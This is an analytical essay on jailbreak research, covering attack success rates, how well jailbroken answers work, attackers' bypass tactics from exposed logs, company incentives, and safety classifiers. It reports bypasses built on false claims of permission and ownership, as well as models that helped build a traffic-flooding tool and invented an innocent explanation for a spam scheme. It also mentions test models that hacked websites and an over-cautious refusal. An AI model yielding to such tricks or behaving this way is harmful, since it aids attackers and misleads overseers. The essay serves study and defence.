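Most stories about jailbreak research report an attack success rate instead of using a severity scale. This rate is the share of test prompts on which a jailbreak gets an answer counted as harmful, so it depends heavily on which prompts the testers chose and which answers they counted as harmful. To interpret the rate, a reader also needs a baseline, such as results for other models or for the same requests without a jailbreak.

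The Chinese company DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 for R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's and reportedly cost far less. At the end of that month, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania announced that 100% of their attacks on R1 had succeeded. Fortune (2025) reported that the model "failed every single test".

Cisco had picked 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests, and run a program that searched for a way to jailbreak the model on each one. The assessment cost less than $50. Software detected refusals, and people helped to verify the jailbreaks. Cisco describes a success as an "affirmative answer", so an answer could count without being correct or useful. The requests also vary widely in seriousness. HarmBench's categories include both chemical weapons and copyright violations, as SecurityWeek noted, and a success in either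 counts the same.

DeepSeek's 100% failure rate was far above the rates for two rival models but close to that of a third. OpenAI's o1-preview complied with 26% of the prompts and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 36%, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. Llama 3.1 405B, from the American company Meta, complied with 96%, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims*. With 50 prompts, Llama blocked two and DeepSeek blocked none, a difference that could easily be chance.

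TechRadar also gives 86% for "GPT 1.5 Pro", which does not exist. The name seems to combine two of the tested models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The figure probably belongs to GPT-4o, since CX Today pointed out that DeepSeek had not done considerably worse than Llama or GPT-4o. Cisco wrote that the other leading models showed "at least partial resistance", a description that would fit even a model that resisted only two of 50 attempts.

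Cisco's test is decent evidence that R1 was much easier to jailbreak than o1-preview by this method, but poor evidence that DeepSeek was uniquely careless, which is how many readers would have understood the headlines. The test also doesn't show how much harm the answers add, because Cisco did not compare them with what a person could find through a search engine.

### The 88% figure

In July 2026 Constantin reported Cisco's work on biological weapons under a headline that included an attack success rate of 88%. The figure almost certainly comes from *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a broader test that Cisco had published in May. Constantin describes success rates from 8% to 88% across 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. *Proprietary Problems* reports rates from 7.89% to 88.30% for 15 models from the same five companies, but its prompts covered all sorts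 of subjects.

Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons out of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Constantin summarised. That is worrying, but it doesn't mean that 88% of requests for such information succeeded.

The 88.30% also comes from one model in one setting. The table gives the rates for some of the models, first when the attacker sent a single prompt and then when they could continue the conversation and adapt.

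| Model | Single prompt | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Turning on Grok's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, roughly halved the rate in conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite has a poor result in the first column but the best result of all 15 models in the second. A reporter could therefore name a different "safest" model depending on which column the press release emphasised. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn* (2026) avoided this problem by reporting both kinds of test and the effect of the reasoning mode.

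The May test counted a wide range of results as successes, from the alarming to the trivial. With single prompts, hate speech (27.5%) and profanity (26.5%) got through most often. In conversations, attackers succeeded in 61% of attempts about murder but only 4% of those about bomb threats, though each figure is based on 75 attempts or fewer. They also succeeded in 41% of attempts at "prompt extraction", which normally means getting a chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions. Anthropic doesn't try to prevent this in Claude, and publishes the instructions itself.

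Conley and Chang acknowledge the limits of their numbers. Cisco's team chose many prompts because they were already known to work well, and made some of the prompts about violence and self-harm deliberately difficult. Conley and Chang relied on existing labels of success and failure without judging the answers again. They tested the models alone, without the extra filters a finished product might have, and they warn readers not to treat the results as a "ground-truth harm rate". A headline can easily quote the 88% figure but has little room for these caveats.

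An attack success rate also doesn't measure false refusals. A model that refused every request would score a perfect 0%. Constantin reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak. A test that measures only attack success would not penalize the model for those refusals.

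These rates are most useful for comparing models, or versions of one model, on an identical test. But Conley and Chang cite research by Ren and colleagues, who found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability. A company can therefore improve its score partly by building a more capable model, without making much progress on safety itself.

### Whether the answers are any good

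A jailbroken model may agree to help and then give useless help. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a scoring method that measures how specific and convincing an answer is, as well as whether the model refused. Compared with human judges, the earlier scoring methods examined in the paper greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked, partly because the jailbreaks that got past a model's refusal training also tended to make the model less capable.

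Testers can't easily or safely check whether an answer about weapons is correct. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, then jailbroke the models and marked their answers. Some jailbreaks cut accuracy by as much as 92%, though the loss varied greatly between methods.

It seems plausible that simple jailbreaks would often get better answers than elaborate ones, because an elaborate jailbreak may bury or distort the question, while merely claiming to have permission leaves it unchanged.

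More recent evidence is more worrying than the early studies. The universal jailbreaks that AISI tested reduced the models' accuracy only slightly. Constantin reports that in summer 2025, after an upgrade, hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, and experts who read some of the conversations judged the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the accounts. These users had not necessarily jailbroken ChatGPT, but the case shows that a current model's answers on such subjects can be good enough to worry experts.

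A reader can't tell from the success rate whether a reported jailbreak produced dangerous information, so it would be a mistake to assume that it didn't. A story that quotes an expert's opinion of the model's answer is much more useful than one that quotes only the percentage. GAO's check with a bomb squad commander is a good example.

### The bypasses that criminals use

The best argument for taking simple bypasses seriously is the study of attackers' prompts that Cisco Talos published in August 2026. The prompts came from records that AI coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex keep of what users type. The hackers had accidentally exposed these records online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

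Besides claiming permission, attackers often claimed to own the equipment involved, and in many cases they did not have to prove it. Talos found no sophisticated techniques for tricking the models, and the pattern was the same across different companies' products.

One of these attackers, who seemed to know little about programming, wanted a tool for flooding websites with traffic until they stopped working. The attacker claimed to be testing the defences of a home network, and the model built the basic tool. It began to object later, when the conversation made the real purpose clearer, and it kept objecting, but by then the attacker had enough to start. The attacker already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions belonging to other people.

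Another operator was building a system to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The model at first described the plan as "phishing-adjacent" because the recipients had never signed up. When the operator said they were former users of his own website, the model accepted this, reversed its judgement and invented an innocent explanation for file names that suggested otherwise.

The methods in both cases were at least as simple as the poem and evil-twin jailbreaks in the newspapers, though neither case looks much like those. On Anthropic's scale, a false claim of permission would presumably score high for ease and discoverability, and also for breadth because it unlocked so many kinds of task.

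The capability gain is harder to score because it depended on the user's skill. Talos found that beginners could produce working malicious tools, but the tools had limited functions and the beginners could do little to improve them. The bulk email system broke down constantly, and its operator spent much of his time getting the model to fix its own mistakes. Skilled attackers got far more, including a steady supply of previously unknown software flaws to sell or report. The same simple jailbreak was therefore much more dangerous when skilled attackers used it, and a demonstration by a journalist or researcher can't show that difference.

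The study is biased towards careless attackers, since it covers those who left their records in the open. More careful ones may use subtler methods, and some may not bother with bypasses. Talos saw one attacker give up on a model that refused and switch to an uncensored one, which completed the task. Talos also belongs to Cisco, which sells protection for AI systems, though logs of real crimes are harder to slant in favour of its products than a set of test prompts.

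At least one news story about an easy bypass had already reported something close to what Talos found. The New York Times survey of May 2026 included the LayerX loophole in Claude, which relied on the same kind of claim. The Star reprinted the survey with a photo caption that called fooling AI systems "almost trivial".

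## Why would a news story change what an AI company does?

News coverage can influence an AI company when it reaches people the company depends on, such as customers, staff and investors, or people who can hurt it, such as regulators, courts and rivals. Most of the well-documented pressure on AI companies in 2026 came from these groups, but little of it began with a jailbreak story. More often it began with AI models that broke into other organisations' computers during tests, without any user tricking them.

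### Customers and staff

A business that buys a chatbot doesn't want to be ridiculed for it, so its supplier has a reason to act quickly. Fullpath acted quickly after the one-dollar car story, presumably because it had hundreds of other dealers as customers.

Most of the evidence about the companies that make the underlying models concerns what they fear. In its October 2026 prospectus, the document a company issues before it first sells shares to the public, Anthropic warned that a dispute with the Pentagon could damage its reputation and lead customers to delay or forgo purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The dispute was about military uses of Claude rather than jailbreaks, but a company that expects customers to react to one kind of bad publicity probably expects them to react to other kinds too.

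Staff can resign and tell reporters why. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that Anthropic responded by pointing to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow down. Both already existed, so the publicity produced a statement, which takes much less effort than a change in practice.

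In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive describes a stronger effect through recruitment (Amodei, 2026). When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this, and that something similar sometimes happens with customers or the media. This is plausible, but he doesn't name the practice, calling it only "X", and the account makes his own company look good.

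### Investors and the November pause

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start training its next model at least six weeks late. He also said it had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found inadequate for more capable models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his explanation. The release pause has more to do with jailbreaks, because a jailbreak has to get past these classifiers, among other safeguards.

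Amodei said that no specific incident had led to the training delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He attributed the release pause to Anthropic's own assessment of its classifiers. GAO had released its report on chatbots and attack plans 12 days before the announcement, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the report influenced either decision.

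Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that they rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, and they closed up 15.86% at $106.45. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026), a Korean market report, mentions the view that the safety measures had increased trust in the company. But it also points to bargain hunters, since the shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, so the rise doesn't clearly show that investors reward caution.

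The shares may have risen for other reasons. The whole market rose that day, and Reuters reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in a new kind of encryption, a finding that might have impressed investors more than any delay. The shares had also gained 10.98% the previous Friday, before the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). At most, the price shows that the delays didn't frighten investors much, which could still matter to the next company that wonders whether it can afford a pause.

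Investors can also press a company to move faster. Anthropic's prospectus says that its success depends largely on building the best models, and that the models' abilities may therefore advance faster than its safety measures (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). A shareholder who mainly wants Anthropic to stay ahead has a reason to dislike delays.

### Regulators, courts and rivals

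The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14, 2026. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). On October 26 the agency demanded that Anthropic executives testify. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

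The request for marketing materials suggests how a jailbreak story could cost a company money. The FTC can investigate deceptive practices, so its staff can compare what the company told customers about its safeguards with what it knew. A published jailbreak could help them do that.

But the FTC issued these subpoenas over a different problem, unreleased models that had hacked websites or acted deceptively in tests. It's also unclear whether news coverage started the investigation. The FTC opened it in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Walker (2026) points out in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that it was already under way when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later stories may have added urgency, but this incident,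 the best known, can't have been the original cause.

A Florida lawsuit has the clearest link to a news story. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026 over ChatGPT's safety. On September 26, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Two days later, Uthmeier cited that report when he asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026). He wanted the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety.

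The Axios story didn't cause the lawsuit, which was already three months old, and it was mostly about how the models themselves had behaved. But Uthmeier's motion also quoted researchers who had tested ChatGPT's guardrails for minors and concluded that there were none. OpenAI answered that it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry. Company lawyers could see from this case how quickly a news report can end up in a court filing, and a company that fears its internal records will follow has one reason to write less down.

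A company's rivals can benefit from a bad story about it, and sometimes they are the source. Amazon, whose researchers found the Fable 5 bypass, also sells models that compete with Anthropic's. Fortune (2026) quoted one analyst who thought it wouldn't hurt Amazon much if the leading company had a setback. It also mentioned reports that the researchers had gone to Anthropic before the White House, which would fit an ordinary attempt to get the flaw fixed. Amazon's motive is uncertain, but a company that expects competitors to test its models has another reason to find the flaws first.

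### How long to leave a flaw open

Economists who study software flaws have a simple way to describe how such pressure affects a company. The vendor, meaning the company that sells the software, chooses the repair time *t* that minimises

C(t) + kL(t)

*C* is the cost of the repair, which is higher if the vendor has to hurry. *L* is the loss to customers, which grows while the flaw stays open. The vendor bears only a share *k* of that loss, for instance through refunds or lost sales.

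Suppose C = 100/t and L = t, with *t* in days. (These numbers and those in the examples below are invented.) The vendor then minimises 100/t + kt. Waiting one more day saves it about 100/t² in repair costs and adds *k* to the loss it feels. The best time to finish is when these two amounts are equal, so t = 10/√k. A vendor that feels 4% of its customers' loss (k = 0.04) takes 50 days, and one that feels 25% (k = 0.25) takes 20 days.

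Publicity raises *k*, because customers who know about a flaw can complain, sue or leave. If the vendor bore the whole loss, it would finish the repair in 10 days, which is also the time that minimises the combined costs to the vendor and its customers. Those costs are 52 for a 50-day repair, 25 for a 20-day repair and 20 for a 10-day repair, so in this example most of the saving comes from the first increase in pressure. Researchers have measured how fast software makers patch publicised flaws, so the prediction that publicity speeds up repairs is testable.

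The model fits AI less well than ordinary software. If a criminal uses a jailbroken chatbot to attack a hospital, the hospital may never have been a customer of the chatbot's maker. When L includes losses like these, the company probably bears only a very small share of them.

Ridicule doesn't fit the model at all. When a chatbot swears at someone who asked it to, nobody loses much, so L is close to zero, and so is kL, however large *k* becomes. The company still has a reason to act because the story itself hurts it. The model also assumes only one kind of repair, but a company with a jailbreak in the news can choose between a cheap one and a thorough one.

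### A narrow fix or a general one

Suppose a narrow fix costs a company 1 and a general fix costs 20. The narrow fix leaves a 50% chance that someone finds a variant and a second story appears, while the general fix prevents this. If a second story would cost the company 10, the narrow fix has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, which makes it much cheaper than the general fix. If a second story would cost 40, the narrow fix has an expected cost of 21, and the general fix is slightly cheaper. The two are equal when a second story costs 38.

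A company that chooses the narrow fix in the first case is acting rationally and not especially cynically. It expects the next story to do it little damage, which is often true of stories that mock a harmless answer.

The chance of a second story matters as much as its cost. If reporters routinely came back to test variants, and this raised the chance from 50% to 95%, the general fix would be the better choice whenever a second story cost more than 20. A single follow-up test might therefore encourage hardening more than several new jokes about the original bypass would.

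The assumption that a general fix prevents every further story was generous, since AISI's testers have broken even the better-defended systems. If the general fix instead leaves a 20% chance of another story, it reduces the chance by 30 percentage points rather than 50, so it is the better choice only if that story would cost more than about 63. If reporters covered every new bypass the same way, no matter how much harder it had been to find, the company would get little credit for hardening and have less reason to pay for it.

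### When secrecy pays

The company could also make the narrow fix and try to prevent the second story by telling outsiders less. Suppose that it spends 2 on this, for example on contracts that forbid researchers to publish, which brings its total spending to 3. The chance of a second story falls from 50% to 20%. But if the story does come out, it costs an extra 20, because the company now also looks as if it had something to hide. With the general fix again preventing any second story, the expected costs are:

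| Cost of a second story | Narrow fix | Narrow fix with secrecy | General fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 20 |
| 40 | 21 | 15 | 20 |
| 80 | 41 | 23 | 20 |

If the second story costs D, the narrow fix costs 1 + 0.5D and secrecy costs 3 + 0.2(D + 20), or 7 + 0.2D. These two costs are equal when D is 20. Secrecy costs 20, the same as the general fix, when D is 65. The narrow fix is therefore cheapest when D is below 20, secrecy when it is between 20 and 65, and the general fix when it is above 65.

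In the earlier case, where a second story cost the company 40, the general fix is better for it than the narrow one, but secrecy is better than both. More publicity can therefore move a company from a narrow fix to secrecy, and only much more publicity moves it to a general fix.

The result depends on how much a company loses when people discover that it kept quiet. If the extra cost of discovery were above 47 instead of 20, secrecy would never be the cheapest choice, and a company facing a costly second story would go straight from the narrow fix to the general one. A legal duty to report problems could have this effect. In October 2026 the US government announced that AI companies must immediately report and remedy incidents, according to Curi, though the announcement followed misuse of government systems rather than a jailbreak.

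Secrecy should also work less well for simple bypasses than for difficult ones. An NDA binds a specialist who signs it, but not a teenager who finds a bypass using a free account and posts a screenshot. If secrecy reduced the chance of a second story only from 50% to 40%, it would never be the cheapest choice at these prices. The model therefore predicts that companies will be most secretive about what outsiders can't easily check, such as internal test results. The NDAs on weapons-related jailbreaks fit this prediction, but companies also have a good safety reason to keep those jailbreaks confidential.

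### Work that nobody sees

So far the company has had only one weakness to deal with. A real safety team has many, and reporters will hear about only some of them. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a theory of what happens when an employer can measure some of an employee's tasks but not others. An employee who has one task of each kind and can divide their time freely will do both only if an extra hour on each is equally rewarding, counting satisfaction as well as money. A bonus for the measured task draws time away from the other.

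Teaching is the standard example. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they will spend more time on what the tests cover and less on things that are hard to measure, such as curiosity. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better to pay a flat salary, even though this removes an incentive that works. The argument applies only when the tasks compete for the same time. If teaching for the test also made pupils more curious, paying for test scores would help with both.

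Press coverage penalizes an AI company for failures that the public can see. Anyone can test its chatbot, but outsiders can't see whether the company monitors its internal systems or protects its models from theft. Engineers who spend a week stopping the chatbot from writing rude poems can't spend that week on a weakness that no reporter can reach.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 contains an example of safety work that outsiders couldn't see. For eleven months, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with the company's contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Most coverage of the report led with Anthropic's higher estimate of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their makers' intentions. The case shows that a serious lapse can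 last for most of a year without any outsider writing about it, and that the public may learn of it only because the company chooses to publish. It doesn't show that worry about public jailbreaks caused the gap.

An employer can reduce a bonus that does damage, but nobody can reduce press coverage in the same way. The alternative is to make more of the hidden work visible. Johnson reported that Anthropic now gives some outside evaluators "employee-like access", and such evaluators could check whether a classifier is switched on. How much this helps would depend on whether they were free to publish their findings.

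### Are embarrassing jailbreaks worth publicising?

AI companies want people to believe they can make their models safe, whether or not they can. People already test this whenever they try a jailbreak, but their results are scattered and easy to ignore. Supporters of publicity argue that if more people saw the results, they would trust the companies' claims less and press the companies harder to slow down or do better. They think even a silly example is useful, because a company that has tried and failed to stop its model from saying something harmless may also fail when the subject is dangerous.

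Critics reply that good security work begins with a list of the threats that matter, and that most jailbreaks in the news would not be on it. If a company has to spend its time on those jailbreaks, it will get better at avoiding embarrassment, and people may then wrongly believe that its models are less dangerous.

The disagreement is largely about whether success at preventing harmless answers predicts success at preventing dangerous ones. Davies found a gap between safeguards on biological misuse and those on other subjects. This favours the critics, because an easy bypass in a neglected subject is then weak evidence about the subjects a company defends most heavily. The Talos study favours the supporters, because real attackers got help with hacking by falsely claiming permission, the same kind of trick that makes a model look foolish.

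A harmless example can still be a fair test if the company has tried about as hard to prevent it as it tries elsewhere, and if there is no easy way to block it. Swear words fail the second condition, since a simple output filter can remove them without making the model any better at recognising harmful requests. False claims of permission are a much better test. A company can't block them with a list of forbidden words, so it would have to find a way to check who is asking, which would also hinder criminals.

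## Do companies repair the weakness or only the reported example?

Companies do both, and which they do seems to depend mostly on the subject. When companies have repaired an image generator or a system that gave silly answers after a news story, people who tried again soon afterwards have often got past the repair. A few companies have made their models much harder to jailbreak on biological weapons and, more recently, cyberattacks, but apparently not mainly because of press coverage.

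### Mindgard and OpenAI

The Mindgard findings that the BBC reported in June 2026 were part of a longer dispute with OpenAI. On January 1 that year, Mindgard found a way to make ChatGPT produce sexualised images of real and fictitious people. It reported the problem to OpenAI on January 28 and published it on February 19, according to its notice, *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had fixed the problem. Mindgard then tweaked the same prompt and kept getting images that worried it, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026). If that account is right, OpenAI's fix was narrow.

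In May Mindgard reported a different prompt, adapted from a popular joke. It produced violent and sexualised pictures although its wording asked for neither. Jim Nightingale, the Mindgard researcher who worked on it, wrote that the pictures left him in tears. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images*, the BBC reviewed examples from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model.

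OpenAI's documentation describes two checks that should have prevented this. Text classifiers check the request before the system draws anything, and a reasoning model checks the picture before the user sees it. The second check's failure is harder to explain than the first's, because the prompt looked innocent but anyone who looked at the pictures could tell what they were.

InternetUA reported that Mindgard received an automated reply from OpenAI, which added protections against this type of request only after Mindgard went to the BBC. TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible*, published on June 19, 2026, already included Mindgard's response that small changes to the prompt still worked.

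OpenAI announced two repairs in about five months, and Mindgard says it got around both with small changes. The main problem with this evidence is that nearly all of it comes from Mindgard, which sells security testing. A count of attempts would also help in judging it.

In July, Mindgard gave Axios a video of a jailbreak that made Grok produce sexual and violent images. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) acknowledged that Grok refused repeatedly when Axios tried the prompt itself. The number of attempts matters because, according to Mindgard, repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Grok's maker, by then called SpaceXAI, did not reply to Axios.

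Other reporters counted how often Grok produced sexualised images. In an earlier test that Malwarebytes describes, it did so for 45 of 55 prompts (82%). Five days later it did so for 29 of 43 (67%), even when the reporters said that the people in the pictures had not consented. With so few prompts, the drop could be chance. Whatever the company did in those five days, it did not remove the weakness.

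In October, researchers announced a fairly consistent method for getting nude images out of newer models from both OpenAI and Google, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026). OpenAI's image safeguards had been drawing similar coverage since February. Because these were new models, the result doesn't show that any particular repair had failed. But if bad publicity were enough to harden a safeguard, it should have hardened OpenAI's by then.

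### Google's pizza and Microsoft's banned words

The best-known case of a company removing mocked answers one at a time is Google's AI Overviews, though it did not involve a jailbreak. In May 2024 Google began showing these short AI-written answers above its search results to everyone in the United States. Within days people were sharing screenshots in which Google advised them to put glue on pizza, an idea from an old Reddit joke, and to eat a small rock every day, which came from the satirical newspaper The Onion. The Verge reported that Google was manually switching off the feature for particular searches as the screenshots spread, so answers often vanished soon after people posted them.

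A week later Liz Reid, who ran Google Search, described more than a dozen technical improvements. Google would detect nonsensical questions better, rely less on satire and on posts by ordinary users, and show AI Overviews less often where they had not been helpful. She wrote that Google doesn't simply fix searches one by one. The changes were broader than the manual removals, and Google made them within weeks of the ridicule, without a government order.

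Google's fixes didn't fully work. In June, The Verge found that Google would still tell people how much glue to put on a pizza, partly because journalists had written about the original mistake and Google was now citing one of their articles.

Microsoft added safeguards to its image generator after fake nudes of the singer Taylor Swift went viral in early 2024, according to Michigan Public (2024). In March, CNBC reported that a Microsoft engineer, Shane Jones, had been warning the company since December that the tool made violent and sexual pictures from mild prompts. Two days later, CNBC found that Microsoft had blocked several phrases from the story, including "pro choice" and "four twenty". Other prompts from the story, such as "car accident", still produced disturbing pictures.

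Jones had also written to the Federal Trade Commission, so the press was not the only pressure on Microsoft. But the choice of phrases suggests that Microsoft was responding to the story. Jones had been making his general complaint for three months, and Microsoft probably would not have chosen those phrases if it had been working from that complaint.

### Security theatre and the case for quick blocks

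The security writer Bruce Schneier popularised the term "security theatre" in his 2003 book *Beyond Fear*. He distinguishes being secure from feeling secure, because a measure can improve either without the other. Buyers or voters who can't judge how secure a measure makes them will often choose one that makes them feel secure. Airport checks that target the method of the last attack are a standard example, because they reassure passengers but an attacker can choose another method.

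Schneier doesn't think security theatre is always a waste. In a later essay he cites tamper-resistant packaging, which American drug makers adopted after somebody poisoned a painkiller in 1982. A determined poisoner can get a needle through the seal. But the danger was tiny and people were far more afraid than it warranted, so a cheap measure that reassured them did some good. A company that blocks a rude poem might make the same defence, but it fails if the danger is real, because the reassurance then makes people less careful than they should be.

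*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, examined published examples of AI red-teaming and found little agreement about what testers should look for, how long they should spend, what they should publish or what the company had to do about the results. The paper concluded that red-teaming is useful, but that treating it as an answer to every risk comes close to security theatre. Companies often respond to news stories about jailbreaks by saying that they red-team their models extensively. This can be true even if a company tested the wrong things or did not fix the failures it found.

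The argument for quick blocks is that they give engineers time to work on something better. Many people will try a working prompt the day a newspaper describes it, and few of them could devise a variant, so a block stops most of them. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) sets out a plan of this kind. Anthropic expects to adjust its classifiers in one to ten days, and to take weeks or months over new defences when an attack reveals a fundamental weakness. Its choice between them depends partly on whether the jailbreak is widely known, which is the first factor it lists. Other factors include how good the jailbreak is and how much a repair would bother legitimate users.

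That rule gives publicity a definite role even at a company that mostly worries about weapons. It is sensible, because more attackers can use a public jailbreak. But it mainly affects how fast the company blocks the reported prompt, and nothing in it requires the company to fix the underlying weakness. After a mocking story, the company has less reason to fix the weakness, since the ridicule has stopped and the reported prompt no longer works.

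Quick blocks on published prompts seem common enough that testers plan around them. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected jailbreak techniques from papers, code repositories and online forums, but usually rewrote them before use. They expected the original wording to work less well because companies patch widely circulated prompts, while the underlying mechanism carries over to a new version. They did not measure how much worse the originals performed, but rewritten versions of public techniques still worked very well against two of the four companies they tested.

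### How a classifier covers more than one prompt

The clearest examples of hardening use safety classifiers. Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers" start from a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content to block and allow. A language model uses the rules to write many example conversations in a range of styles and languages, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. One classifier checks what the user sends, and another checks the model's answer as it is being written and can stop it partway through.

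This should work against variants for two reasons. First, the training examples cover a subject rather than a single prompt, so the classifier has some chance of recognising a request that nobody has made before. Second, another classifier checks the model's answer, which looks much the same whether the user got it through role-play or some other method. An attacker now has to get past both the model and the classifiers in the same conversation and still end up with a useful answer.

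If the boundary between allowed and blocked uses is in the wrong place, engineers can rewrite the rules, generate new examples and retrain. Anthropic did this for biology in the summer of 2026, with advice from outside experts on which harmless uses to allow.

### The public challenge

Anthropic asked people to try to break the classifiers before using them to protect a product. In the first study, 405 invited testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on an early version. None found a universal jailbreak that got answers to most of the questions as detailed as an unguarded model's.

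In February 2025 Anthropic challenged the public to get past its classifiers and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. An automatic grader told participants how complete each answer was. Anthropic reports that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question but only four did so on all eight. It estimates that those four took 50 hours on average, and at least 33 hours each.

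A method that had worked on seven questions did not simply work on the last one, which took everyone who solved it at least three more hours. The successful jailbreaks also produced less detailed answers than a version of the model without safeguards, averaging 4.8 points for detail over the eight questions, compared with 7.0. Anthropic points out that part of that gap exists because people moved on as soon as they had a passing score, so it overstates how much the jailbreaks damaged the answers.

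This challenge is a much better test than a company's figure for one reported prompt, since the testers were free to invent any variant. But the classifiers Anthropic later put into its products were smaller and had to block fewer harmless requests, so they may have been easier to break than the ones in the challenge. On the other hand, participants needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader for the sixth question, and a real attacker who can't tell a correct recipe from a wrong one wouldn't have that help.

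Anthropic then started paying for the same work, at $1,500 to $26,000 for each universal jailbreak in this area. It calculated that a skilled tester who needed 50 hours would earn $520 an hour at the top reward.

Its later classifiers need far less computing power and block fewer harmless requests, and other companies have built similar systems. For GPT-5.6, released in summer 2026, OpenAI describes a fast check that sends conversations about biology or cybersecurity to a slower model, which decides whether to block the answer. On two of the three versions, OpenAI also monitors the model's internal activity. If that activity suggests a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text and runs another check on it.

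OpenAI attacked this system with its own software, using over 700,000 hours on specialised chips. The best universal jailbreak it found barely reduced the model's abilities. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks, against 83.6% for the normal model. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded in 10% of tasks, and after further repairs it succeeded in none. The last result covers only that jailbreak, so it can't show whether the repairs would stop others.

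### How long an expert needs

The best independent evidence comes from the UK's AISI, which records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The table combines its earlier test results, including those Davies described, with two from 2026.

| System | Subject | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading systems | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Later of the two, released six months afterwards | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
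| One model in Davies' talk | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other kinds of harm | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 | Cyberattacks | Often within hours |

The figure for GPT-5.5 comes from The Decoder, which also reports that OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response but that AISI could not verify the final version. OpenAI reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of GPT-5.6 testing. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

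This looks a lot like the Mindgard case, with a repair to the reported example and then another variant, but here the variant was much harder to find. AISI's testers are among the best in the world, and they still needed hours, even though OpenAI gave them the exact wording of its rules, the reasoning of its monitoring model and immediate notice of what the classifiers had flagged. A narrow fix is much less of a problem when the next variant is that hard to find.

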